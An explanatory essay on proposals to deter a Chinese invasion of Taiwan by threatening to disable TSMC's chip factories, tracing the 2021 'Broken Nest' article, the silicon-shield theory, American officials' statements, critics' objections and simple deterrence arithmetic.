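# Threatening to disable chip factories and data centres as a deterrent

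## Chip factories, data centres and how deterrence works

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and the People's Republic of China claims the island as its own. If Chinese forces invaded and approached the chip factories, someone would have to decide whether to disable the factories first. That could be the Taiwanese government, the company that owns the factories, a foreign supplier that services the machines, or an ally with bombers in range. Some strategists want Taiwan and its partners to commit to disabling the factories and announce this in advance, so that China's leaders don't expect to gain working factories by invading.

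Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, writes that officials and think tanks in the United States, China and Taiwan run war games about the plants of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest chipmaker. He adds that the US government has considered evacuating TSMC's engineers or sending troops to guard the factories. A related idea is for a state to threaten to sabotage a rival's data centres, where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI), to stop an AI project it considers dangerous. An invading army can also capture data centres, and their owners then face much the same choice as the owner of a chip factory.

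### What a fab does

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, which are thin polished discs. It builds the circuits layer by layer. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, etch away or add material following the pattern, and then repeat the process. An advanced wafer needs many hundreds of these steps, spread over months. A packaging plant then mounts the finished chips and wires them up. Packaging has become demanding for AI processors because it joins the processor and its memory in a single module.

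Finer patterns allow more transistors to fit on a chip. Manufacturers label each process generation in nanometres (5, 3 and now 2). The labels no longer measure any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer and denser process. A fab needs an EUV machine to print the finest patterns. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth of the wavelength used by the previous generation. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them, so they are a chokepoint, an input that one firm or country supplies and that nobody can soon replace.

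Having the machines is not enough to make chips. TSMC has the most practice at this, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and bringing it up to volume now takes five to seven years.

### Why so much of it is in Taiwan

TSMC began in Hsinchu in 1987. It pioneered the pure foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms, according to In Business Phoenix's *High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona*. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, attributes Taiwan's dominance to early specialisation, rapid scaling and an ability to protect customers' intellectual property. That protection matters because a chip designer has to hand its most valuable secrets to the foundry, and will do so more readily if the foundry sells no competing products.

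TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China. TSMC's share was a record (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC to hold 44% in 2026 under a wider definition that also includes companies that manufacture their own designs.

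Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, and Kumar both use the usual figure of "over 90%" for Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips. That is probably about right for a narrow range at the very top, but the share falls as less advanced chips are included. TrendForce data cited by van Gerven in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* put Taiwan at 80% of world capacity for processes that use EUV machines, and at 68% for the 16/14-nanometre generation and everything more advanced. Intel and Samsung also both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Being first to market is far from matching TSMC's volume, though, and Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell in the following quarter.

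The United States has spent heavily to bring some of this production home. TSMC's first fab in Arizona has produced 4-nanometre-class chips in volume since the end of 2024, and TSMC says its yield (the proportion of chips that work) is comparable with Taiwan's. The second fab's building is complete, and The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that mass production there will start in the third quarter of 2027. NIST, the US standards agency, says the third fab will use 2-nanometre and later processes and be in production by the end of the decade. On 4 December 2026 President Trump attended the groundbreaking for a fifth phase. The whole plan now totals $265 billion, which according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* should pay for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

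TSMC is growing faster in Taiwan than abroad. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports 13 plants under way in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, projects that factories outside Taiwan will account for about 20% of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and that the United States will account for about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below by 2030. Both projections are second-hand and could easily slip.

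Packaging lags further behind. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that when TSMC's Arizona fab finished its first wafer of AI chips for Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Haver Analytics adds that leading-edge research and trial production are staying in Taiwan. If Taiwan were invaded in the next few years, most leading-edge production would therefore still be there, along with the people who know how to develop the next process.

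### What an AI data centre holds

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of servers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Accelerators, which are chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, do most of the computing. TSMC makes most of the leading ones. Data centres also use ordinary processors, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have revived demand for them. People in the field call the chips and data centres together "compute".

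A captor might want the chips themselves, especially if export controls prevent it from buying them. It could use them on site or remove them. It might also want the stored data, such as company records, government files or a developer's training data, or it might want a trained model. Anyone with a readable copy of a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to train it again.

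A captured chip factory can produce new chips every month if the captor can keep it running, while a captured data centre provides only a fixed stock of chips that soon become outdated. The owner of a threatened data centre can erase an AI model stored there and keep a copy on another continent, but a chip factory can't be backed up this way.

### Punishment, denial and the denial of gains

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an action by convincing them it would leave them worse off. Strategists distinguish several ways to do this.

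Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker even if the attack succeeds. For example, a nuclear-armed state may promise to strike an attacker's cities if it loses territory. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that it will not achieve its aim, as when a country lines its coast with mines and anti-ship missiles to keep an invasion fleet from getting ashore. Denial of gains prevents a conqueror from using the resource it captures. Banks do this with dye packs, which ruin the stolen notes after the robber leaves.

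Credibility is how strongly the threatened party believes that the threat will be carried out. A shopkeeper who swears to burn down his own shop rather than let a gang take it has a credibility problem. The gang knows that once it is inside, he would lose the shop and gain nothing by burning it.

A small piece of arithmetic shows how these fit together. Let *p* be the chance that an invasion succeeds, *V* the value the attacker places on the territory itself, *G* the extra value of capturing working factories, and *C* the cost of the war. If leaving things as they are counts as zero, a calculating attacker invades only when

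*p* × (*V* + *G*) − *C* > 0.

Punishment raises the attacker's losses, *C*, denial lowers its chance of success, *p*, and denial of gains removes *G*, the value of capturing the factories intact. If the attacker thinks there is a probability *q* that the defender will carry out its threat to disable the factories, the prize it expects from winning is *V* + (1 − *q*) × *G*, where *V* is the value of everything else it would gain.

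Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* = 0.6, *V* = 100, *G* = 20 and *C* = 65. Without a threat against the factories, invasion is worth 7 to the attacker, so it invades. If it fully believes the threat, invasion is worth −5 and it does not invade. If it only half believes the threat, invasion is still worth 1, so it invades. If *V* is 200 instead, the attacker invades in all three cases, because the factories are too small a part of the prize to change its decision.

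In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) makes the same argument without the algebra. He argues that the costs of invading Taiwan have outweighed the benefits for 75 years, and that the chip industry has become one factor in that comparison over the last 25. He expects a threat against the factories to help "on the margin", which fairly describes what removing *G* can do.

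China buys advanced chips from Taiwan in peacetime, so disabling the factories would also cut off a supply it already relies on. That part of the threat is punishment, and it raises *C*. Taiwan, the United States and everyone else who buys the chips would lose the same supply, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

### Who disables whose facility

Three quite different acts can put a fab or a data centre out of use, and an argument for or against one does not necessarily apply to the others.

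| Who acts | Whose facility | Aim | Who bears the direct loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, or its own government | Its own | Keep a captor from using it | The party that acts | Taiwan disables TSMC's fabs during an invasion |
| An ally or a friendly supplier | A partner's | Keep a captor from using it | The partner, who may not have agreed | Britain sinks the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in 1940 so that Germany cannot take it |
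| An opponent | A rival's | Keep the owner from using it | The rival | A state sabotages a rival's data centre to halt an AI project |

When an owner or an ally threatens to disable a chip factory or data centre, the threat is aimed at an invader and is carried out only if the invader attacks. An opponent's threat is aimed at the owner and can be made even if no invasion is expected. Taiwan may decide to sacrifice its own industry, but an ally that does so without Taiwan's consent destroys the property of the people it claims to be helping.

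Accounts of the Taiwan debate often confuse Taiwan disabling its own chip plants with the United States attacking them. Kumar writes that a US Army journal has advocated bombing TSMC's plants. He does not name the article, but he probably means the one that McKinney and Peter Harris published in 2021 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. McKinney, however, says that under the proposal Taiwan's leaders would make the threat, and the United States would support them but never act on its own. He attributes the "America will blow up TSMC" version largely to a Chinese disinformation campaign, which left out that the plants would be destroyed only if China invaded.

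### The silicon shield

An older, more reassuring theory holds that the factories protect Taiwan simply by existing. Craig Addison, the Hong Kong-based electronics business writer who named the theory, noted in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000) that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware. He argued that a Chinese attack would cut off much of the world's supply and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. This made American intervention "highly probable", even though Washington had never promised it. He compared the situation to the Gulf War, in which he thought the American-led forces cared more about Kuwait's oil than about Kuwait. He also expected Beijing to see the danger, since President Jiang Zemin was an engineer and a former electronics minister.

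In that version, the deterrent is the American fleet, which would come because of the chips. A second version emerged later, as China also came to depend on Taiwanese chips. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made this argument in an August 2022 interview, saying that an invasion would leave the factories "non-operable" and bring economic turmoil to both sides (Taipei Times, 2022). SemiWiki, a trade site, compares this to the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War.

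A column in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth, arguing that Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most, while the United States has tried to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945. This is a good argument against treating chips as the main reason for American support, but they may still strengthen a commitment that began for other reasons. Nobody can test this directly, because there is no Taiwan without fabs for comparison.

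If the shield does work, current policy is weakening it in two ways. Trump has pressed Taiwan to reduce the concentration of chipmaking on the island, and Jacobs reports that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants about 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to move to the United States. Every fab that opens in Arizona reduces what Americans would lose if Taiwan fell. McKinney also points out that the more chips export controls withhold from China in peacetime, the fewer it could lose in a war.

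Both versions of the shield also depend on working factories. The United States has a reason to protect the chip supply, and China has a reason not to disrupt it, but neither reason has much force once the fabs stop, whether from shelling, a blockade or a deliberate decision. Addison wrote about factories that a war would damage or cut off, and did not consider that China might capture them in working order. Customers who had feared losing their chips would then have a motive to come to terms with China, and the industry that was supposed to deter an invasion would be one of China's gains from invading.

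## The proposal to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invades

In November 2021, *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed removing that gain in advance by having Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris are scholars of international security. McKinney teaches at Air University, the US Air Force's academic institution, and Harris at Colorado State University. They did not write on behalf of the American government, but the article appeared in an army journal. Data Center Dynamics reports that it was the US Army War College's most downloaded paper of 2021.

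In 2024, McKinney recalled two inspirations, the silicon shield and Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels. In the novels, humans try to hold off an alien invasion by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to a hostile universe, which would destroy them. The threat against TSMC is similar because Taiwan would ruin something that both it and China need.

### The argument in six steps

McKinney and Harris don't number their premises, but their argument runs like this:

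1. Taiwan and the United States can no longer rely on stopping an invasion by force.
2. An American threat to fight a great-power war over Taiwan is too dangerous for Beijing to find it fully believable.
3. China's leaders weigh the costs of invading against the benefits.
4. Losing TSMC would damage other things those leaders want badly, above all economic growth and stability at home.
5. Taiwan can convince Beijing that it would destroy the fabs.
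6. Therefore Taiwan should threaten to destroy them if China invades.

McKinney and Harris think that China could probably overrun Taiwan even if American forces intervened. President Truman discouraged an attack in 1950 by sending a fleet into the Taiwan Strait, and President Clinton sent two carrier groups to the region in the 1990s. Clinton's show of force worked, but it also persuaded China's leaders to invest heavily in anti-ship missiles. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told McKinney and Harris that China aims to complete a successful invasion in 14 hours and expects the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This is one unnamed source describing a goal, so it's weak evidence of what China could do. Their longer-term argument, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that China is next door to Taiwan and cares more about the island, so the United States would have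 to win an open-ended arms race to be able to reliably stop an invasion again.

If American forces can't stop the invasion, they can threaten to widen the war, for example by striking the Chinese mainland. Such a war could turn nuclear, and it would be ruinous for the United States even if it won. Beijing knows this and may doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. McKinney and Harris add that relying on a military threat could even encourage an attack. If Chinese intelligence concluded that the United States wouldn't fight, or would fight and lose, invading could become the rational choice.

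One objection to the third step is that nationalism and the Communist Party's need for legitimacy might drive China's leaders to take Taiwan whatever the consequences. McKinney and Harris admit that they can't rule this out, but reply that Beijing has tolerated the status quo for decades while calling Taiwan a core interest. They also quote Mao Zedong, who told the American diplomat Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he wouldn't want Taiwan back yet because it was full of counter-revolutionaries and so "not wantable". McKinney and Harris want to make it unwantable again. But Mao was speaking when the United States had clear military superiority, so his patience is weak evidence of how a Chinese leader who expects to win would act.

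The case that TSMC matters to China's other goals is mostly economic. China made only 6% of the semiconductors it used in 2020, and McKinney and Harris call TSMC its most important supplier. If the fabs stopped, they expect China's high-tech industries would come to a halt in the middle of a major war and the damage would last for years afterwards. They think the Party would then have no chance of meeting its modernisation targets for 2035 and 2049. The 6% figure covers chips of every kind and doesn't separate TSMC from other foreign suppliers, so it doesn't measure how much China depends on TSMC in particular.

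McKinney and Harris call the fifth step "the challenge" and offer two ways to meet it. Taiwan's leaders could announce now that they will never let an adversary have the industry. The article cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders suffer politically at home when they back down from a public threat. Taiwan could also build an automatic mechanism. In the War College's podcast on the article, McKinney described a device that would destroy the equipment in the fabs without further orders. This is meant to solve the shopkeeper's credibility problem. But in the article, the mechanism acts once someone has confirmed an invasion, so a person would still have to decide under great pressure, only earlier. As a precedent, McKinney and Harris mention Sweden's threat to its own iron ore mines in the Second World War.

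The conclusion also depends on judging that the threat is worth the harm it could cause. McKinney and Harris argue that demolishing the chip industry would harm Taiwan's people far less than a great-power war fought on and around their island. That comparison holds if the threat replaces American military intervention. If the United States fought anyway, which they say nobody can exclude, Taiwan could suffer both the war and the loss of its factories.

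### The rest of the package

Accounts of the proposal usually stop at the factories, but McKinney and Harris wanted several other penalties alongside them:

- **Armed resistance.** Taiwan would buy mobile missiles and sea mines to make a landing costly, and prepare its 23.5 million people for civil disobedience and guerrilla warfare. In the podcast McKinney also suggested that Taiwan double its defence budget, then about 2% of its economic output.
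- **Sanctions.** The United States, South Korea and other allies would plan in advance to stop chip exports to China, along with the specialised inputs that a handful of American companies supply.
- **Refuge for engineers.** Taiwan's chip engineers would have somewhere to go, and a plan for getting there quickly. McKinney's reasoning is that people can rebuild destroyed equipment, given time, but only if the people who know how to do it have escaped.
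- **Allied nuclear weapons.** Washington might signal that an invasion would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build their own nuclear arsenals.

They also suggested that Taiwan threaten chip factories on the Chinese mainland with missiles, which would be very different from disabling its own.

McKinney and Harris concede that none of these punishments would be enough to deter an invasion by itself. In the podcast, McKinney said the same about the loss of the chip industry specifically. The invented numbers from the previous section illustrate why. If China values Taiwan itself at 200, invading is worth 67 to it, and losing the factories lowers this only to 55. The lost chip imports and all the other penalties would together have to lower it by at least another 55 to deter China.

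The article also brings in a cost which that arithmetic left out. The earlier formula counted leaving things as they are as zero. McKinney and Harris think that waiting has become costly for China, because Taiwan's people feel less and less connected to the mainland and Washington seems to be drawing closer to Taipei. They call this the cost of restraint. If it is *R*, then China invades when

*p* × (*V* + *G*) − *C* > −*R*.

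In the milder case where China values the rest of Taiwan at 100 and fully believes the threat against the factories, invading is worth −5. This deters China if it loses nothing by waiting, but if waiting would mean a loss of 6, China invades anyway.

For this reason they pair the threats with reassurance. Washington would state plainly that it has no plans to support an independent Taiwanese state, while still opposing any attempt to settle Taiwan's status by force. It might also reduce its forces near Taiwan, but only after the other penalties were in place, so that Beijing didn't see a chance to invade. McKinney told the podcast that he expected the package to keep the peace for about ten years, but he didn't think it would settle the dispute.

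### From a Taiwanese threat to an American one

The article mostly supports McKinney's later insistence that Taiwan was meant to make the threat. He and Harris write that the strategy depends on the United States doing nothing that China's leaders would see as an act of war. If the United States bombed an island that Beijing considers its own territory, it would plainly violate that condition. One sentence could confuse readers, however, because it calls on "the United States and Taiwan" to plan a scorched-earth strategy together.

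Many later accounts left out Taiwan's role. Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers* described the article as a recommendation that the United States threaten TSMC's facilities. A cruder version had already spread in Chinese. Robbins (2023), in *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips*, reports that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found 2,900 suspicious items from Chinese actors or accounts in a wave that began in December 2021. Many claimed that the United States would blow up TSMC. Others attacked Taiwan's government or questioned its chances of resisting, so the total includes more than claims about the factories.

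In September 2022, an online video claimed that the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, had confirmed a decision to destroy TSMC. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳影片「摧毀台積電!美國真的宣布了!美國財政部長葉倫親口確認」?* (2022) found no such statement and traced the idea to the 2021 article, which it described as the scholars' personal opinion. The following month, Bloomberg reported that American officials had done hypothetical planning for evacuating Taiwan's chip engineers. According to Robbins, the same report said that destroying TSMC was not under consideration.

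Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Trump's first term, then made the American version harder to dismiss as propaganda. In November 2022 he said in passing that he didn't think the United States would ever allow China to take the factories intact. He went further in a March 2023 interview, quoted in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023), saying that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". He compared the choice to Britain's attack on the French fleet. Asked whether the plants would be gone, he said he couldn't imagine they would be intact.

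O'Brien didn't say that a plan existed. Semafor's interviewer guessed that a former national security adviser would probably know of one, but O'Brien had been out of office for two years. Later that month, at a press conference in Taipei, he distanced himself from the interview. FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023) reports that he said the industry wouldn't survive a war with China, and that China is the only country threatening to invade. He was now predicting the effects of a war, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement about what the United States and its allies would permit.

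Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, said much less than his critics suggested. At a Milken Institute conference on 2 May 2023, a panel host asked how American chip policy could help deter China. Moulton began by describing the threat to blow up TSMC as "one of the interesting ideas out there that is floated for deterrence" (Washington Times, 2023). He added that it wasn't necessarily the best strategy and that the Taiwanese really didn't like it. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, called it a terrible idea. Moulton replied twice that he wasn't promoting it, but also said that American policymakers were actively debating such things.

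A Chinese television channel posted a clip of Moulton's remarks. The Taipei Times transcription of the clip begins mid-sentence, after he had presented the threat as other people's idea. The clip kept his comment that the threat wasn't necessarily the best strategy. Taiwan News printed a stronger version as a direct quotation, in which he says the United States "should" make the threat. Moulton accused the Chinese Communist Party of clipping his words selectively, and Taiwan's defence minister promised not to tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities.

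### Colby's position

Elbridge Colby, a defence strategist who served in Trump's first administration, is the clearest advocate of the American version. According to Hioe's *Bad Taiwan Takes*, he approved of the Moulton clip by sharing a post from a pro-Beijing influencer. Around the same time, Colby wrote that it would be insane to let China have TSMC untouched. In a February 2024 post, he called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes", meaning the minimum to expect, if China was taking over Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* (2024) reports that he doesn't think the decision should be left to Taiwan's government or military. His wording in the February post fits that reading, since he asked whether "we" would be so insane as to leave the company alone.

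Colby has defended the proposal as a deterrent as well as a form of damage control. The Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict* reports his view that leaving TSMC intact would make an invasion more likely. McKinney and Harris reason similarly, but they would leave the destruction to Taiwan, while Colby would let the United States carry it out. Tom's Hardware does not clearly distinguish the two positions. It also attributes to McKinney and Harris's 2021 article the view that China would care much less about Taiwan without its chips, but the article explains China's growing assertiveness by the military balance and Taiwan's political drift away from the mainland.

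Trump chose Colby for the Pentagon's top policy post in December 2024, and Colby still holds it, now with the title Under Secretary of War for Policy. His known comments on destroying TSMC all seem to date from before he took office. His silence since then is only weak evidence that he has changed his mind, because he now favours saying less in public. In the US Department of War's *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026), he praises the more guarded habits of the Cold War and says the administration won't discuss everything in the open.

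Colby's official strategy conflicts with the first step of McKinney and Harris's argument. A Bulgarian news article, *САЩ* (2026), reports that he named "deterrence by denial along the first island chain" as an American priority in remarks at NATO headquarters in November 2026. The first island chain is the line of islands off East Asia that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. McKinney and Harris had called denial in that region a losing effort. Someone who believes in denial can still want the chip factories disabled if it fails, and Colby's posts seem to take that position.

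### Which step each critic rejects

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, David Sacks rejects step 3 as it applies to economic costs. He accepts that losing Taiwan's chips would hurt, but China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed. He thinks Beijing would attack only if it had already accepted the economic losses, so the prospect of ruined factories wouldn't deter it. McKinney's answer is that China hasn't invaded yet because of the costs, not because it lacks a motive. Sacks also rejects the conclusion, arguing that talk of demolition helps Chinese propagandists and could make the Taiwanese less willing to resist. This objection applies most strongly to an American threat.

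Flournoy also objects to step 6. She put the damage to the world economy at $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would cause enormous damage even if the fabs survived, and that her position implied buying chips from occupied Taiwan. Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson, whom McKinney quotes, objected that wrecking the fabs would lock in the worst outcome. McKinney answered that the deterrent works because it locks in that outcome.

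Some critics dispute the six steps' unstated assumption that undamaged factories would be worth something to a conqueror. Sacks argues that the fabs would fail without American machinery and servicing. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, similarly compared a captured TSMC to a golden hen that couldn't lay golden eggs in October 2022. McKinney thinks this kind of reassurance comes close to encouraging China to try. He expects Chinese engineers to eventually find a good enough way to run the equipment.

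The Taiwanese defence minister's promise affects step 5 because it gives Beijing less reason to believe a threat that Taiwan's own military disowns. Robbins also mentions critics who said that only a strong defence backed by the United States would deter China. They reject the argument's starting point, the move from denial to punishment.

### McKinney's 2024 version

By December 2024 McKinney preferred a "soft kill", in which the machines would be shut down remotely. Bloomberg had reported that May that ASML could do this to its EUV machines in Taiwan, which he took as a sign that Taiwan and its Dutch supplier had adopted a modified form of his idea. He thinks a soft kill could stop the machines almost simultaneously and avoid accidental destruction, a real worry with the automatic device he had described in 2021. He also argues that a threat involving ASML and the Dutch government is more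 credible than one from Taiwan alone.

McKinney doesn't dwell on how these changes alter the original proposal. Involving the Dutch may make the threat more credible, but it also gives a foreign company and government a say in the fate of Taiwan's main industry. The target has also narrowed, from TSMC's facilities in the 2021 article to mainly its EUV machines in the new version. In 2021 he and Harris mainly wanted to punish China by cutting off its chips, and denying it a possible technological windfall was secondary. In 2024 he puts more weight on ensuring that Beijing can't hope to profit from an invasion.

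His own replies to critics also count against a shutdown that leaves the machines physically intact. He tells Collins and Erickson that the deterrent is stronger the more certain it is that an invader would get no working fabs. He also warns that Chinese engineers would eventually manage without foreign support, so they might learn to restart the machines.

McKinney himself raises a more immediate problem. China might cut Taiwan's internet cables before invading, so that the shutdown command never arrived. He wants better satellite connections as a backup. He also thinks American export controls make the threat more necessary. If China can't buy the most advanced chips and fails to develop its own, its leaders may conclude that seizing Taiwan's industry is the only way to get ahead in computing.

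## Would losing the factories change Beijing's decision?

Making an invasion unprofitable deters China's leaders only if profit affects their decision. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks chips hardly matter to them. He writes that Beijing would be just as determined to control Taiwan if the island were a poor farming society. He also doubts that the chance to take over TSMC would push China into a war.

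Sacks is right that Beijing wanted Taiwan before the island made chips, but that doesn't determine how much Beijing would risk to take it. Beijing may want Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips and still risk less for it if the factories would be lost. McKinney makes the same reply and thinks the argument from history misunderstands deterrence.

Sacks's point that China would accept the economic costs before attacking is true of any government that knowingly goes to war. It leaves out the times when the same government weighed the costs and decided to wait, which are the only times deterrence works. To show that the threat is useless, Sacks would need to show that a loss of this size could not change Beijing's decision, and he asserts this more than he argues for it.

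McKinney's evidence also doesn't show that the prospect of losing chips affects Beijing's decision. He points to 75 years without an invasion, but by his own dating the chip industry has been a factor for only the last 25. China held back during the first 50 too, when American forces were much stronger than its own. This history supports the more general idea that Beijing is deterred by the harm an invasion would bring it.

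Russia's invasion of Ukraine seems to support Sacks, but Vladimir Putin could avoid part of the economic damage. His choice is therefore weaker evidence of what a leader would do if the damage were unavoidable. According to Newsmax, Washington now points to Putin when anyone doubts that an autocrat would accept economic damage to seize territory. But *The Chain of Peace*, by the political scientists Pham and Scholten (2026), notes that Russia redirected its energy exports after 2022 with manageable disruption. China would find it much harder to replace Taiwan's most advanced chips, because nobody else makes them in comparable quantities.

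*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) puts McKinney's kind of reasoning into a formal model. Disputes between rival countries arise for reasons outside the model, much as China's claim to Taiwan has nothing to do with chips. The rivals then negotiate, and if the talks fail they fight. The chance of war depends on what the two sides would give up by fighting, which depends on their trade. So chips could affect whether the dispute over Taiwan ends in war even though they didn't cause it. Whether they do depends on what Chinese leaders think.

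### What Chinese writers want from TSMC

McKinney cites two Chinese writers as evidence that influential people in China count TSMC's factories among the benefits of taking Taiwan. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist whom McKinney describes as a former director of the research office of China's State Council (its cabinet), called for seizing TSMC to protect China's industrial security. That December the columnist Chen Feng called Taiwan's chip industry a potential "springboard" for transforming the Chinese economy and escaping the middle-income trap, in which a country's growth stalls before it becomes rich. McKinney admits that these two examples may not settle the matter.

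The examples also support different conclusions. Chen Feng's column, whose title referred to the quietly rising dawn of peaceful unification, is evidence that he thinks TSMC would be valuable to China, but not that he thinks it would be worth a war. Chen Wenling did talk about seizing the company, but she was giving her own opinion, and McKinney cites no official who adopted it.

He doesn't cite an official denial of Chen Wenling's call to seize the fabs either. In December 2021, the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body that handles relations with the island, published a full-page refutation of McKinney and Harris's proposal that Taiwan destroy the fabs. That was about six months before Chen's call, so it isn't evidence that Beijing rejects the idea of seizing them.

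Chinese officials have complained about the threat several times since. In March 2023 the foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States claimed to want peace while secretly drawing up a plan for "the destruction of Taiwan". Perhaps the threat worries Beijing. Sacks thinks Beijing is using the threat to convince the Taiwanese that Washington sees them as a pawn. The complaints are consistent with either explanation, and both could be true.

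A commentary from August 2026 deals with what China should do with TSMC after taking control. yam News (2026), in *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？*, summarised a post by Hupan Kanju (湖畔看局), a Beijing social media account that covers Taiwan. The account proposed three assurances for the company and the Taiwanese public after unification:

- TSMC would keep its managerial autonomy and its ability to build up technology, whatever the political changes.
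- Taiwan's precision manufacturing would be combined with the mainland's huge market.
- Smaller firms and service businesses would grow alongside it, so that ordinary people shared the gains.

In making these promises, the writer evidently expects TSMC to still be working, and treats its future as a test of how well Beijing would govern the island. That gives the factories a value beyond their chips, because a newly impoverished Taiwan would be harder for an occupier to run. But the post is a commentator's plan for what happens after unification, and it doesn't show how much the factories count in Beijing's decision whether to fight.

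Donald Trump made a much stronger claim in July 2024, when he told Bloomberg that China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan because it didn't want to lose the chip plants, which he called the "apple of President Xi's eye". Even McKinney thinks this may be an overstatement. The United States Institute of Peace's *Costly Conflict* says it is unclear how much Xi Jinping would sacrifice to change the status quo. On the public evidence, Beijing probably takes the factories into account, but nobody outside the leadership knows how much weight it gives them.

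### How much the threat adds to the war itself

Even if Beijing cares a lot about the factories, a threat to disable them might add little, because a war could ruin them anyway. The formula in the first section ignored this. It assumed that China would get working factories if it won and nobody disabled them, and it included the loss of chip imports in the general cost of war. Separating these gives the added deterrence, meaning the amount by which the threat lowers the value of invading:

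*p* × *q* × *r* × *F* + *r* × *s* × *L*

Here *p* is still the chance that the invasion succeeds, but *q* has a new meaning. The other terms, all as Beijing judges them, are:

- *q*, the chance that captured fabs would run if nobody disabled them
- *r*, the chance that the defender carries out the threat
- *F*, what China would gain from owning fabs that run
- *s*, the chance that China would go on receiving Taiwan's chips if nobody disabled the fabs
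- *L*, the value of that supply to China

The first half of the formula, the denial of gains, matters only if China wins and could have run the fabs. The second half, punishment, doesn't include *p*, because a defender that disables the fabs early in the war cuts off the supply even if the invasion later fails. To avoid counting the same chips twice, *F* should cover only what China would gain by owning the fabs rather than buying from them, such as chips that export controls now keep from it and the power to decide who else gets chips.

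This example uses invented values of *p* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5, *F* = 20 and *L* = 30. If the war would probably ruin the fabs and stop the supply by itself (*q* = 0.1, *s* = 0.1), the threat adds 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1. If the fabs have a good chance of surviving (*q* = 0.6, *s* = 0.5), the threat adds 3.6 + 7.5 = 11.1, about five times as much.

Suppose the rest of Taiwan is worth 100 to China and its other losses from the war come to 45. China also has to count the chip supply it expects to lose even without a threat, which is (1 − *s*) × *L*.

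| | War probably ruins the fabs (*q* = *s* = 0.1) | Fabs may well survive (*q* = 0.6, *s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of invading without the threat | −10.8 | 7.2 |
| Added deterrence | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| Value of invading with the threat | −12.9 | −3.9 |

The threat changes China's decision only when the fabs have a good chance of surviving a war. When the war would probably ruin them, the silicon shield already gives China enough reason not to invade. If the rest of Taiwan is worth 200 instead, the second column starts at 67.2 and falls only to 56.1, so China invades regardless, as Sacks argues.

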